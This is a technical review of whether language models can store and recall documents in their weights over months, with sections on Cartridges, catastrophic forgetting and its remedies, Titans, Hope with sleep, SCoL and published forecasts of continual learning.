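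The fleet maintenance plan falls in between. A model that reasons in writing could go through the ships one by one, recall each ship's yard and when that yard closes, and leave February free for the *Maren*. After fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to search for these facts, but it still has to recall the closing dates at the right moment. The two-hop results suggest that it will usually miss the clash if it writes the timetable without reasoning through these steps first. None of these experiments tested a task like this directly.

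### Cartridges: training the context instead

When a model reads a document, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and stores them in its key-value cache. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a much shorter cache for the same document, called a Cartridge, while keeping all the model's weights frozen.

If they simply trained the Cartridge to predict the document's tokens, it reproduced the text perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on other kinds of questions. They got much better results with a method they call self-study. The model reads one part of the document at a time and writes conversations in which it quizzes itself about the contents. Training then adjusts the Cartridge so that the model's predictions with the Cartridge match its predictions with that part of the document in view:

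loss = Σ KL( p(next token | document part, conversation so far) ‖ p(next token | Cartridge, conversation so far) )

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they are identical. On tests with documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. At that rate, the ferry report would use about as much memory as 5,200 tokens. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which extends the method to large document collections, gives a compression range of 10 to 100 times.

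One document was a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written sources. It was far too long for Llama 8B's 128,000-token context window. With the Cartridge, the model translated better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. Cartridges for separate documents also worked together without further training, so an archive could hold one for each report.

Like an adapter, a Cartridge is a small file of trained numbers that works with only one model, and Eyuboglu and colleagues call it an adapter in their formal definition. But an adapter becomes part of the calculation applied to every token, while a Cartridge takes the place of a document in the context window. Since the model's own weights stay frozen, a Cartridge meets the broad criterion but not the weights criterion. Someone who cares only that the information is stored in trained numbers rather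 than text might reasonably disagree.

### A fine-tuned GPT-4o

Commercial services for fine-tuning GPT-4-class models existed by November 2024. That month, Balesni and colleagues reported results with GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and *FineTuneBench* (2024) compared how well several such services add knowledge to a model.

If a developer saved a fine-tuned GPT-4o in November 2024 and didn't train it further, it would have met the weights criterion by May 2025, because GPT-4o could state the invented facts and combine them in writing, and saved weights don't change on their own. It is the earliest GPT-4-level candidate that the published experiments support, although an earlier one may well exist.

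GPT-4o's pass is weak because the training material consisted of short questions and answers about invented couples instead of a report, and it included hundreds of examples of the kind of question in the test. GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini when it wrote out its steps, which Balesni and colleagues suspect was due to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They don't report whether fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o's general capabilities. The best evidence for learning whole documents comes from Llama 3 8B, which is below GPT-4's level.

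No one seems to have published a retest of a fine-tuned GPT-4-level model after six months, and there would be little reason to run one if the weights hadn't changed.

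## Forgetting when a model is trained again

If the owner of a fine-tuned model trains it on new documents every week, the model has to retain the ferry report through about 26 more rounds of training in six months. Experiments on small models suggest that it would retain very little of the report with ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment from September 2026, a model learned 100 batches of facts in sequence and could recall only about 1% of the facts at the end.

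### Why new text damages old knowledge

Each training step adjusts the weights to suit the text being learned at that moment. Suppose a model has learned that the *Maren* goes to the Tolvik yard. Its owner now trains it on a report about a second company, whose ship, the *Sunniva*, goes to the Brekke yard. Nothing in the new gradient concerns the *Maren*, but the two facts share many weights. For a small step, the loss on the old report changes by about

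change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_old and g_new are the gradients for the *Maren* and *Sunniva* reports. Training on the *Sunniva* report makes the model better at the *Maren* report if the gradients point in similar directions, and worse at it if they point in opposite directions.

Once a model has learned the old report thoroughly, g_old is close to zero, so one small step does almost no damage to what the model remembers of it. But the next thousand steps all move the weights towards values that suit the new text, and nothing moves them back towards values that suit the old report.

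A model that can no longer recall a fact can still retain some effect of training on it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked the probability that a model gave to a plain statement of each fact. Even when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability that training had given it. In these cases, 68.8% of the answers gave the newest fact instead. A model that has just been trained on a text about the *Sunniva* might therefore say that the *Maren* goes to Brekke, although it still gives Tolvik a higher probability than it did before it learned about the *Maren*. These figures come from training on repeated statements. After training on varied examples, the model forgot only three facts in this way, so variety may help a model retain facts as well as learn them.

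### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is replay, mixing old text into the new training data. It can work well for general knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new collections of text. A small share of the original data, with a suitable learning-rate schedule, kept the loss of earlier performance close to negligible.

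A small sample is unlikely to include any particular report, though. If a model trains on one new document a day for 182 days and repeats all the earlier documents each time, it processes 16,653 documents instead of 182. Its owner also has to keep all the text, and searching that text would be simpler.

Another remedy penalises changes to important weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016):

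loss = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new text, w_i is the current value of a weight, and w*_i is its value after the old training. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight. It is the squared slope of the loss with respect to the weight, averaged over the old examples. λ sets the overall strength of the protection. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss if F_i is 10, but only 0.002 if F_i is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little to the old predictions.

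EWC has to store two extra numbers, w*_i and F_i, for every weight it trains, and it makes new material harder to learn. In a replication under the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on small image tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

A developer can also give each document its own new weights, such as a separate adapter, and freeze the old ones. If the software loads only the ferry report's adapter for questions about that report, later training can't affect the answers. But the software then has to choose the right adapter, and a question that combines two reports needs both. Adding all the adapters together avoids the choice, but each new adapter changes the combined weights, so the model can still forget older documents even though their adapters are frozen.

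Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, compare the costs:

| Remedy | Storage | Training | Answering questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | High | Medium | No delay | May require keeping private text |
| Penalty on changes | Low | Medium | No delay | Restricts new learning |
| Added capacity | Medium, and grows | Low | Slight delay | Weaker transfer between tasks |

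### A hundred batches of facts

In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how long facts last under these remedies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on 100 batches of questions and answers, making ten passes over each batch before moving to the next. They did not reuse earlier batches, and the model got no information about which batch a test question came from.

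The experiment used three datasets. One had 10,000 random pairs of character strings. Another had 10,000 questions about invented things, such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers. The third had 5,000 real questions from public tests, minus any that the model could already answer in at least one of five attempts.

The main comparison covered all 16 combinations of four methods:

- **Replay.** Before each new batch, the model generated 300 practice texts. The new version then learned to match the old version's predictions on them, so the method didn't need to store any earlier data.
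- **Self-distillation.** A penalty kept the model's predictions on the new batch close to its predictions before training.
- **Synaptic intelligence.** This is a relative of EWC that judges a weight's importance by how much its movement reduced the loss during training.
- **Merging.** Software added the finished adapter to the main weights after each batch and started a fresh one, instead of training the same adapter throughout.

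The model learned each batch almost perfectly at first, so low final scores mostly reflect forgetting. Zhang and colleagues measured how fast it forgot by calculating R(*a*), the average accuracy on a batch after the model had learned *a* more batches. The half-life is the smallest *a* at which R(*a*) is below half of R(0). *ForgetBench* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but counts edits to a model's knowledge instead of batches, so the two studies' half-lives aren't directly comparable.

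The table shows the share of all answers that the model could still give after batch 100, with the half-life in batches in brackets.

| Method | Random strings | Invented facts | Real questions | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0% (1) | 1.4% (1) | 1.3% (2) | 1.2% |
| Replay, the best single method | 4.2% (4) | 7.5% (6) | 12.5% (11) | 8.1% |
| All four methods | 18.5% (19) | 41.8% (32) | 44.3% (32) | 34.9% |
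| Best combination for each dataset | 23.2% (19) | 41.8% (32) | 54.8% (44) | 39.9% |

On the invented facts, using replay and merging together gained 31.0 percentage points over plain fine-tuning, while their separate gains add up to only 7.7. EWC alone did poorly, with final scores of 1.0%, 4.5% and 4.5%. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points for all four methods on the real questions.

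Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping a frozen adapter for every batch and adding them all together. When used with the other methods, this raised retention slightly on the two natural-language datasets, but the gains were within the variation between runs. Storage also grew with every batch.

The test measured only recall, because it used the exact questions from training. A model that passed it might still fail to answer the same questions when they were paraphrased, and the study included no two-step questions.

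### What the average hides

The 8.1% for replay doesn't mean that the model could still recall 8.1% of the first batch. It is an average over 100 batches, and the model had only just learned the last of them. Zhang and colleagues report separate scores for the newest 10 and newest 50 batches, from which one can work out the average for the oldest 50:

| Method | Batches | Random strings | Invented facts | Real questions |
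|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Newest 10 | 41.9% | 52.2% | 78.5% |
| Replay | Oldest 50 | 0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| All four methods | Newest 10 | 93.9% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| All four methods | Oldest 50 | 0% | 18.1% | 15.9% |

With all four methods, the model still remembered almost everything from the last ten batches but had forgotten nearly every random string from the first half of its training.

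A simple model makes the same point. Suppose that every batch starts at 100% and that forgetting is exponential with a half-life of h batches. The final average is then

average = (1/100) × Σ 2^(−a/h), for a from 0 to 99

An average of 8.1% implies a half-life of about 5.3 batches. The first batch would have gone through almost 19 half-lives, leaving about two answers in a million.

The measured half-lives for replay (4, 6 and 11 batches) are somewhat longer than the formula predicts for each dataset (2.5, 4.8 and 8.3). Part of the difference arises because the paper's definition rounds up to a whole batch. The rest suggests that accuracy falls more slowly than an exponential curve at first, then faster.

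### The cost to everything else

The model also has to stay at GPT-4's level, and retaining the facts didn't protect its other abilities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A version with replay, synaptic intelligence and merging averaged 13.0% after 100 batches of invented facts and 13.4% after the real questions. Frozen adapters averaged 26.8% and 28.8%, still more than 40 points below the original model.

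Gentler training might avoid some of this. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that with well-chosen settings, including the learning rate, a model could learn a new task about as well with little or no forgetting. Most of the damage it measured was in tasks that require writing an answer, such as programming and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 throughout and didn't search for a gentler one. However, they also found big losses on a multiple-choice test, which required no writing. It is still unknown whether better settings would protect a model through a hundred rounds.

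### New skills, changed facts and experience

Learning unrelated facts is only one kind of further training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on several kinds of change, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the model's instructions or notes without changing its weights. The others are plain fine-tuning, self-distillation (SDFT), two forms of reinforcement learning (GRPO and SDPO), Cartridges, and a version of test-time training that resets after every input.

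In the test on new domains, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score in all three domains. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. A system that keeps rewriting its own instructions can therefore forget even if its weights stay fixed. Cartridges and test-time training showed no steady improvement.

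The changed facts came from comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, based on the words it shared with the correct answer. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 on the last set, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. In the main text, this drop is evidence that SDFT corrupts knowledge it should leave alone.

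The paper's appendix reports a cleaner version of the test that weakens this conclusion. It excludes edits that only changed a page's formatting, and it gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this version, SDFT didn't lower the score on unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for untrained SDPO, and GRPO's score on unchanged facts stayed level. The paper lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing at each step. If the 50 were not among the 500, fine-tuning could not have taught them, and the low scores are weak evidence about memory.

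GRPO did much worse when the feedback was unreliable. When predicting share prices from company filings, year by year, its accuracy fell on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones.

To test accumulated experience, the researchers gave agents chains of actions in a web version of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A 32-billion-weight model completed 32.4% of three-step chains without an ACE playbook of lessons from earlier attempts, and 46.5% with one. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a larger model's successful attempts raised its score on three-step chains from zero to 40.0%. Both methods helped at every length, but success on ten-step chains remained close to zero. Neither result shows an agent learning steadily from its own work, because the playbook wasn't tested on a separate set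 of chains and the fine-tuned model learned from another model's experience.

### How many updates are there in six months?

Six months contain about 26 weekly updates or 182 daily ones. If one update does as much damage as one of Zhang and colleagues' batches, and forgetting is exponential, their half-lives would imply the following:

| Half-life and where it was measured | Left after 26 weekly updates | Left after 182 daily updates |
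|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain fine-tuning, invented facts) | Practically nothing | Practically nothing |
| 6 (replay, invented facts) | 5% | Practically nothing |
| 19 (best combination, random strings) | 39% | 0.1% |
| 32 (best combination, invented facts) | 57% | 2% |
| 44 (best combination, real questions) | 66% | 6% |

A model trained weekly keeps at least half of a report after six months only if the half-life is at least 26 updates. The best combinations achieved this on both natural-language datasets. With daily training, the half-life must be at least 182 updates, which is more than four times the best result. Keeping 90% for six months on the same schedule would require a half-life of about 1,200 updates.

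These estimates are rough, and the daily ones go well beyond the 100 batches that Zhang and colleagues tested. An exponential curve fits some of their datasets better than others. For the best combinations, it predicts that the oldest 50 batches average about 8%, 21% and 32% on the three datasets, but the actual averages are 0.5%, 18% and 32%.

The retention rate for single facts also overstates how well the model could reason with them. If the model has a 57% chance of remembering each of the two facts needed to answer the *Maren* question, and the chances are independent, it has a 32% chance of remembering both.

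Training a model less often may not reduce forgetting. A weekly update may contain seven times as much text as a daily one, and *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that forgetting became severe as the amount of new training data grew. If the amount of text matters more than the number of training sessions, an owner gains little by saving a week's text for one session.

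Limiting how far the weights can move can also limit how many times a model can be updated. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) restricted its updates so that the model's released file stayed exactly the same. After three further updates, the model retained 31% of its recall on the first task. The paper calculates that this method would use up 90% of its capacity within twelve updates, which is less than three months of weekly training.

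### From small models to GPT-4's level

Zhang and colleagues' model is well below GPT-4's level. It scored 68.7% on a revised version of MMLU before the experiment, whereas GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the original. A larger model might forget more slowly because it has more weights to store facts in, but the evidence on whether size slows forgetting is mixed.

Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. In the translation study, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion. Hou and colleagues cite a study of instruction training in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion weights. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study in which some models declined sharply and others barely changed, depending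 on their design and original training. *Tune for Retention* repeated its tests on a 14-billion-weight model and still found catastrophic forgetting under poor settings.

The half-lives of 19 to 44 batches therefore can't simply be scaled up or down for a GPT-4-level model. They were also measured in training without access to earlier examples. A company that kept its users' documents and replayed them could probably reduce forgetting much further, though this would take more storage and training.

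The experiment should be feasible on a stronger model. Phi-4 probably exceeds GPT-4 and has 14 billion weights, as many as the larger model in *Tune for Retention*. But nobody seems to have published such a test on a model that strong with 26 or more updates between learning and questioning, so we can't name a GPT-4-level system that meets the weights criterion when the model has to keep learning during the delay.

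## Models that change their own weights as they read

In the forgetting experiments, an engineer chose the documents and started each round of training. In several newer designs, software changes some of the weights while the model reads, and each change builds on the ones before, as the automatic criterion requires. Some of these designs do well on very long inputs. But in the longest published test with separate updates, after a model had written 100 short passages into its weights one at a time, it answered questions about them less accurately than it had before reading any of them.

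### One small training step at a time

Test-time training means updating some of a model's weights while it is in use. When researchers build this into the network itself, the model has slow weights, which stay fixed after its original training, and fast weights, which change as it reads and act as a small memory. The idea is older than language models. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1992 fast-weight programs, which update the fast weights once for every item in the input.

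For each token, the slow weights produce two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. Roughly speaking, the key represents what the text is about, and the value represents what it says about it. The memory f should output v when it receives k, so the software measures how far off it is and takes one gradient step:

loss = ½ ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

new W = W − η × gradient of the loss

W stands for the fast weights and η for the learning rate. Suppose the memory has only two fast weights and multiplies each by the matching number in the key, then adds the results. The gradient is then the error times the key. Let a value of 1 stand for the Tolvik yard and −1 for the Brekke yard, and let η be 0.5. Treating each sentence as one step, a short passage about two ships would change the memory like this:

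| Sentence | Key | Value | Output before the step | Fast weights after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Tolvik yard services the *Maren*. | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.50, 0) |
| The *Maren* goes to Tolvik every year. | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | (0.75, 0) |
| The *Sunniva* goes to the Brekke yard. | (0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0.60 | (0.11, −0.48) |

After two sentences, the memory's output for the *Maren* is 0.75, which is close to the value for Tolvik. The third sentence is about another ship, the *Sunniva*, whose key is similar to the *Maren*'s. Storing the *Sunniva*'s yard therefore also cuts the output for the *Maren* to 0.11, an example of catastrophic forgetting within a single paragraph.

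If the *Sunniva*'s key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the *Maren*'s, the third step would not have changed the first fact. During the original training, the slow weights can learn to produce keys that keep different things apart. But keys with d numbers have only d directions at right angles to each other, so a simple memory can hold only a limited number of unrelated facts without mixing them up. The memory also stays the same size however long the text is. For a long text, it therefore takes far less space than a key-value cache, which grows with every token, but it can't keep everything in the text.

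The fast weights usually go back to their starting values for each new text. A developer could save them to disk at the end of a session and load them in the next without changing the update rule, but the rule would still overwrite old facts with new ones.

### Titans and surprising text

Titans, a design that Google researchers published in 2024, gives the model a memory that stores surprising input more strongly. In the table above, the first sentence about the *Maren* moved the fast weights twice as far as the second, because by then the memory already half expected the answer. A large gradient therefore serves as a measure of surprise. Titans adds two terms to the basic rule:

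S_t = β S_(t−1) − η × gradient of the loss

M_t = (1 − α) M_(t−1) + S_t

M_t is the memory after token t, and S_t is the change that the token causes. The β term carries some of the surprise over to the following tokens. An announcement that the Tolvik yard will close may be surprising while the date after it is not, and β helps the memory store both. The α term erases a small share of the whole memory at each step to make room. The model uses its slow weights to set α, β and η for each token.

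For a report to last, the model would have to erase very little at each token. For half of a memory to remain after another 200,000 tokens, the length of the ferry report, α could average no more than about 3.5 in a million. For half to remain after six months of reading 30,000 tokens a day, α could average no more than about 0.13 in a million. A model could learn to set α that low, but interference between similar keys would still damage the memory.

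### Hope and parts that update at different speeds

Nested Learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, treats the context window, which changes with every token, and the weights, which are fixed after release, as two extremes of update speed. Their demonstration model, Hope, has a chain of blocks that update at different rates between these extremes.

A block with an interval of C tokens adds up its gradients over the last C tokens and then applies them all at once:

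new θ = θ − Σ η_t g_t, summed over the last C tokens

Here θ is the block's weights and g_t is its gradient at token t. Behrouz and colleagues illustrate this with intervals of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. While reading the ferry report, the fast block would update 200 times, the middle one 40 times and the slow one 20 times. The fast block can pick up a detail within a few pages. The slow block updates only after accumulating gradients over a much longer stretch, so a passing remark is less likely to displace what it has already stored.

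Behrouz, who also led the work on Titans and Nested Learning, says with colleagues that this arrangement delays forgetting but does not prevent it. Hope has to fit new knowledge into a fixed number of weights. With the intervals above, all the blocks also update together every 10,000 tokens, and anything the fast blocks have not yet passed on may then be lost.

### Sleep

Their remedy is a period of "sleep" in which the model takes in no new text and moves recent memories into slower blocks. The software starts it whenever a block is due for an update, and it has three steps:

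1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block, then trains only those, so that the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update.
3. It applies the update, and it clears the temporary weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

Suppose the fast block has stored the month of the Tolvik yard's closure, and an update is about to erase it. The old version of the model can still produce the fact, so it acts as a teacher. The new version has to reproduce the fact without the fast block's old weights, and can store it only in new weights in the slower block, whose existing weights stay frozen.

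Training the new weights combines two aims:

objective = (1 − ρ) × reward − ρ × distance between the two versions' predictions

The second term makes the new version's probabilities match the old version's, on text that the new version writes itself. The reward comes from a copying exercise: the old version writes a text, the new version continues it from its opening, and the software scores the continuation against the original for meaning and wording. A ten-token continuation that needs two edits to match the original, for example, gets a wording score of 0.8. Behrouz and colleagues added this exercise because they found that the new version had received the knowledge but hadn't learned to use it.

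A second phase, called dreaming, builds on SEAL. The model again writes its own practice texts, but with a randomly chosen part of the network switched on to bring in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones. As in SEAL, it then rewards the model for the texts that improved its performance.

In practice, the new weights are spares that the developer includes from the start and switches on as needed. With the illustrated intervals and 30,000 tokens of reading a day, the slowest block would receive about 1,100 additions in six months and have no slower block to pass them on to. The experiments used five small blocks of extra weights. A longer interval would mean fewer additions, but each would have to hold more.

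### Two languages and 200 passages

The most relevant test of sleep for retention used two languages, Kalamang and Manchu, that the underlying models had not learned in training. A plain model that studied one after the other largely fell back to its original level of translation. Hope with sleep kept much more, and with three stages of consolidation it did nearly as well as when it studied each language alone. Models using Cartridges or ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one language so badly that they did worse than the plain model. But the test included only one later language that could cause forgetting, and translation depends on skills the model practises repeatedly, whereas it would not get that practice with a single fact, such as a closing date on page 19 of a report.

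Behrouz and colleagues also varied the schedule in tests on long documents. Adding stages of consolidation improved results, while updating the slowest block more often made them worse. A memory that changes easily takes in new text well but retains older text poorly.

For facts, they repeated SEAL's closed-book test on short passages. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
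|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Full sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming. With 200 passages, the full method gains 14.3 points over no study, but only 4.3 without dreaming. Moving memories between blocks therefore contributes much less here than writing practice texts, which SEAL already did. The full method beats SEAL by three points on 974 questions, and some of that lead could be due to chance. The model also studied all 200 passages in a single training run, so no later material could overwrite them, and the results measure learning more than retention.

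### Ten million tokens in one sitting

The most striking result for Hope with sleep was on BABILong, a test that scatters short factual statements through very long texts and asks questions about them. Hope and Titans did about equally well up to roughly a million tokens, but Titans then got much worse, while Hope was still almost perfect at 10 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failed somewhere beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

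At 30,000 tokens a day, 10 million tokens is 11 months of reading. Even if the amount of later reading is what makes a delay hard, this result doesn't settle the question, because the test is much easier than 11 months of work. The hidden statements are short and simple, and the filler is unrelated text from books. The small models, including Titans and Hope, had also been trained on the benchmark's tasks, so they could learn which kind of sentence to keep, while GPT-4 had not. Without that training, every small model's score fell substantially, including Hope's. In BABILong, the question also comes at the end of one continuous text, so the model answers in the same session in which it read the text.

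### Choosing which layers to change

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, tested a setting much closer to a stream of separate documents. Their method, SCoL, keeps the network's design unchanged and trains an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose which of its 28 layers will store each passage. For each passage, the model lists up to ten layer numbers, such as "20, 24, 27". Software attaches adapters to those layers, trains them on the passage and a list of its implications, and merges the result into the weights. The updated model then chooses the layers for the next passage. It keeps no archive of old passages or searchable store.

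To teach the model to choose well, the researchers had it propose ten lists for each practice passage. They tried every list on a copy of the model and scored it:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop on earlier passages

With λ = 1, a list that leads to 60% on the new passage but lowers results on the earlier ones by 10 points scores 0.5. It would be chosen over a list that leads to 40% without lowering earlier results, which scores 0.4. The software kept the best update and moved on to the next passage. After 50 passages, the researchers trained the original model to prefer the kinds of lists that had scored well, then repeated the process once with new passages.

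They then gave the trained model 100 other passages in sequence. The table compares its accuracy on each passage right after learning it with its accuracy on the earlier passages at the end of the sequence. Every method that involved training used the same lists of implications.

| Method | Straight after each passage | After all 100 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| One adapter trained on all 100 together | 26.52% | 26.52% |
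| SEAL, one passage at a time | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL, whose updates seem to have damaged the model so badly that it could barely answer anything. But after 100 passages, SCoL's accuracy was nearly eight points below that of the untrained model given only the question. On this test, that contradicts the claim in Wang and colleagues' abstract that SCoL improves retention over prompting, which is their term for this baseline.

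With the untrained model as the control, retention is (20.46 − 28.17) / (35.40 − 28.17), or about −1.07. The model may still have retained something from the passages, because a copy given 100 updates on unrelated passages might also score well below 28.17%. But someone who only wants correct answers would have done better to leave the model untrained.

The choice of layers also mattered less for retention than the design suggests. Final accuracy differed by only 0.36 points between SCoL and always updating the last ten layers, well within the variation between runs. SCoL's advantage was in initially learning each passage. Its choices had some logic, since on average 45.1% of the layers it picked were among those with the highest Fisher information for the passage, compared with 35.7% for random picks. But further practice made the choices less varied. After two more rounds, one version of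 the model produced only five different lists of layers for 100 passages.

In a second experiment, the model read documents of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens in segments of 2,048, updating its weights after each, and then answered a question without the text. SCoL scored 42.3% on the shorter documents and 37.0% on the longer ones, compared with 38.0% and 35.5% for the same model with the document in its context window. The untrained model scored 32.5% and 29.5% with no document. Updating all the layers in sequence gave only 23.0% on the longer documents. There were only 40 shorter documents and 20 longer ones, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance. This is encouraging evidence that a model can take in a document piece by piece, but a 64,000-token document involves only about 30 updates, and the question comes right after the last update.

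### Whether any released model qualifies

None of these systems has shown that it can remember a text for months at GPT-4's level. They fall short in different ways:

| System | Does its memory survive the session? | Longest test of later reading | At GPT-4's level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training with fast weights | Normally not | None across sessions | No known version |
| Titans | Normally not | About a million tokens of one text, before a sharp decline | No |
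| Hope without sleep | In its slower blocks, if the software saves them | One later language | No |
| Hope with sleep | Yes, by design | One later language, or 10 million tokens of one text | Not in the memory tests |
| SCoL | Yes | 99 later passages | Probably not |

The memory tests of Hope with sleep used models with at most 8 billion weights, mostly Llama models below GPT-4's level. Behrouz and colleagues also applied their consolidation method to the newer Qwen3-8B, which may match GPT-4 in some respects, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 73.8% to 79.2%. That competition does not test whether the model would remember a report.

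SCoL comes closest in form to meeting the automatic criterion, because each new passage triggers an update that builds on the last. Even if it worked, it would be awkward to offer as a product, because every user would need a separate copy of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes per user. Storing only fast weights or adapters for each user would take much less space.

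No released GPT-4-level model appears to meet the automatic criterion as of autumn 2026. The nearest commercial claim comes from Engram (2026), a start-up that announced $98 million in funding in June. Engram says it trains models to study an organisation's documents in advance to form a "continuously improving memory" for each customer, and that the models get smarter the longer people use them. Microsoft is testing them in its office software. The announcement gives no retention figures and doesn't explain whether each update builds on the last or the company retrains the memory from an archive. Engram's chief technology officer, Sabri Eyuboglu, created Cartridges, which leave the model's weights frozen. If the product works the same way, it would meet neither the weights criterion nor the automatic one.

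## Forecasts of when such a model would appear

Published forecasts of when a language model will keep learning range from 2024, which has already passed, to 2045. Much of the spread comes from people predicting different things. Some predict a chatbot that finds its old notes, others a model that retrains itself every day or learns a job as well as a new employee does. No public forecasting question seems to cover when a GPT-4-level model will reason with a text months after reading it, so these forecasts are the closest substitute.

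### Four premises behind one date

A date for this event rests on four premises: a method works, it works at GPT-4's level, a developer releases it, and a test over months confirms it. The chance that all four come true by a given date is

P(all) = P(method) × P(GPT-4's level | method) × P(release | both) × P(test | all three)

The bar means "given". Someone who is 80% sure of each premise should give the whole event a probability of only 41%, so a forecaster can think each premise likely and still expect the event not to happen.

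How much remains uncertain depends on the criterion. Under the broad criterion, ChatGPT's file memory already seems to satisfy the first three premises, and only the test is missing. Under the automatic criterion, even the method is uncertain.

Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether they are for a working prototype or for wide use. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey of AI safety researchers, asked how likely it was that agents that learn continually would be widespread within three years. Of the seven who answered, five said less than 50%, including three who said less than 30%. One gave 40%, but would have said about 65% for working prototypes that cost, reliability or security problems might keep from wide use. Taken at face value, those figures imply that if working prototypes existed within three years, there would be about a 62% chance (40/65) of such agents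 being widespread by then too. Another respondent expected such agents to take 10 to 15 years. Answers to each of the survey's forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points, so the average would mean little.

Most forecasts leave out the time needed to test the model's memory. A model released on 31 December 2027 can't pass a six-month test before the end of June 2028. To pass in 2027, it would have to be available and have read the text by about the middle of that year.

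### Two predictions that came due

Hunter Jay, who worked in field robotics, made one of the earliest specific predictions. In *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), he wrote that online learning would begin in 2024. GPT-5 or an equivalent model would select training data from all its inputs and outputs, then train on it by itself at least once a day. He gave his individual guesses a probability of about 40% to 70%. This prediction comes close to the automatic criterion, though it doesn't require the model to remember anything in particular months later.

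Jay marked the prediction false in his first review, 15 months later. A year later he marked it false again and said his biggest mistake was predicting some form of continual learning. He was otherwise a good forecaster, and his first review lists 13 predictions as true or mostly true and six as false or mostly false.

His predictions about text outside the weights were much more accurate. He had expected context windows to stop limiting text generation in 2024, and by his own estimate this happened less than a year late. He had also expected GPT-5 to have all of a user's previous chats in its context. His second review still called that prediction mostly false, but said that searching old chats had much the same effect. Self-training didn't arrive at all, but the kinds of memory that satisfy the broad criterion arrived not long after he expected.

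In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong user called testingthewaters made a bolder prediction, giving a roughly 75% chance that a small language model at about GPT-4's level would appear before 1 February 2026 and would constantly update its weights, so that it had effectively no context limit. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false, though testingthewaters pointed out that the deadline hadn't passed yet. No such model seems to have appeared by February or since.

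That prediction failed mainly because its second premise did not hold. Small models that update their weights as they read already existed. testingthewaters named an end-to-end version of test-time training as the closest to what they had in mind, but weren't sure how it would scale to GPT-4's level.

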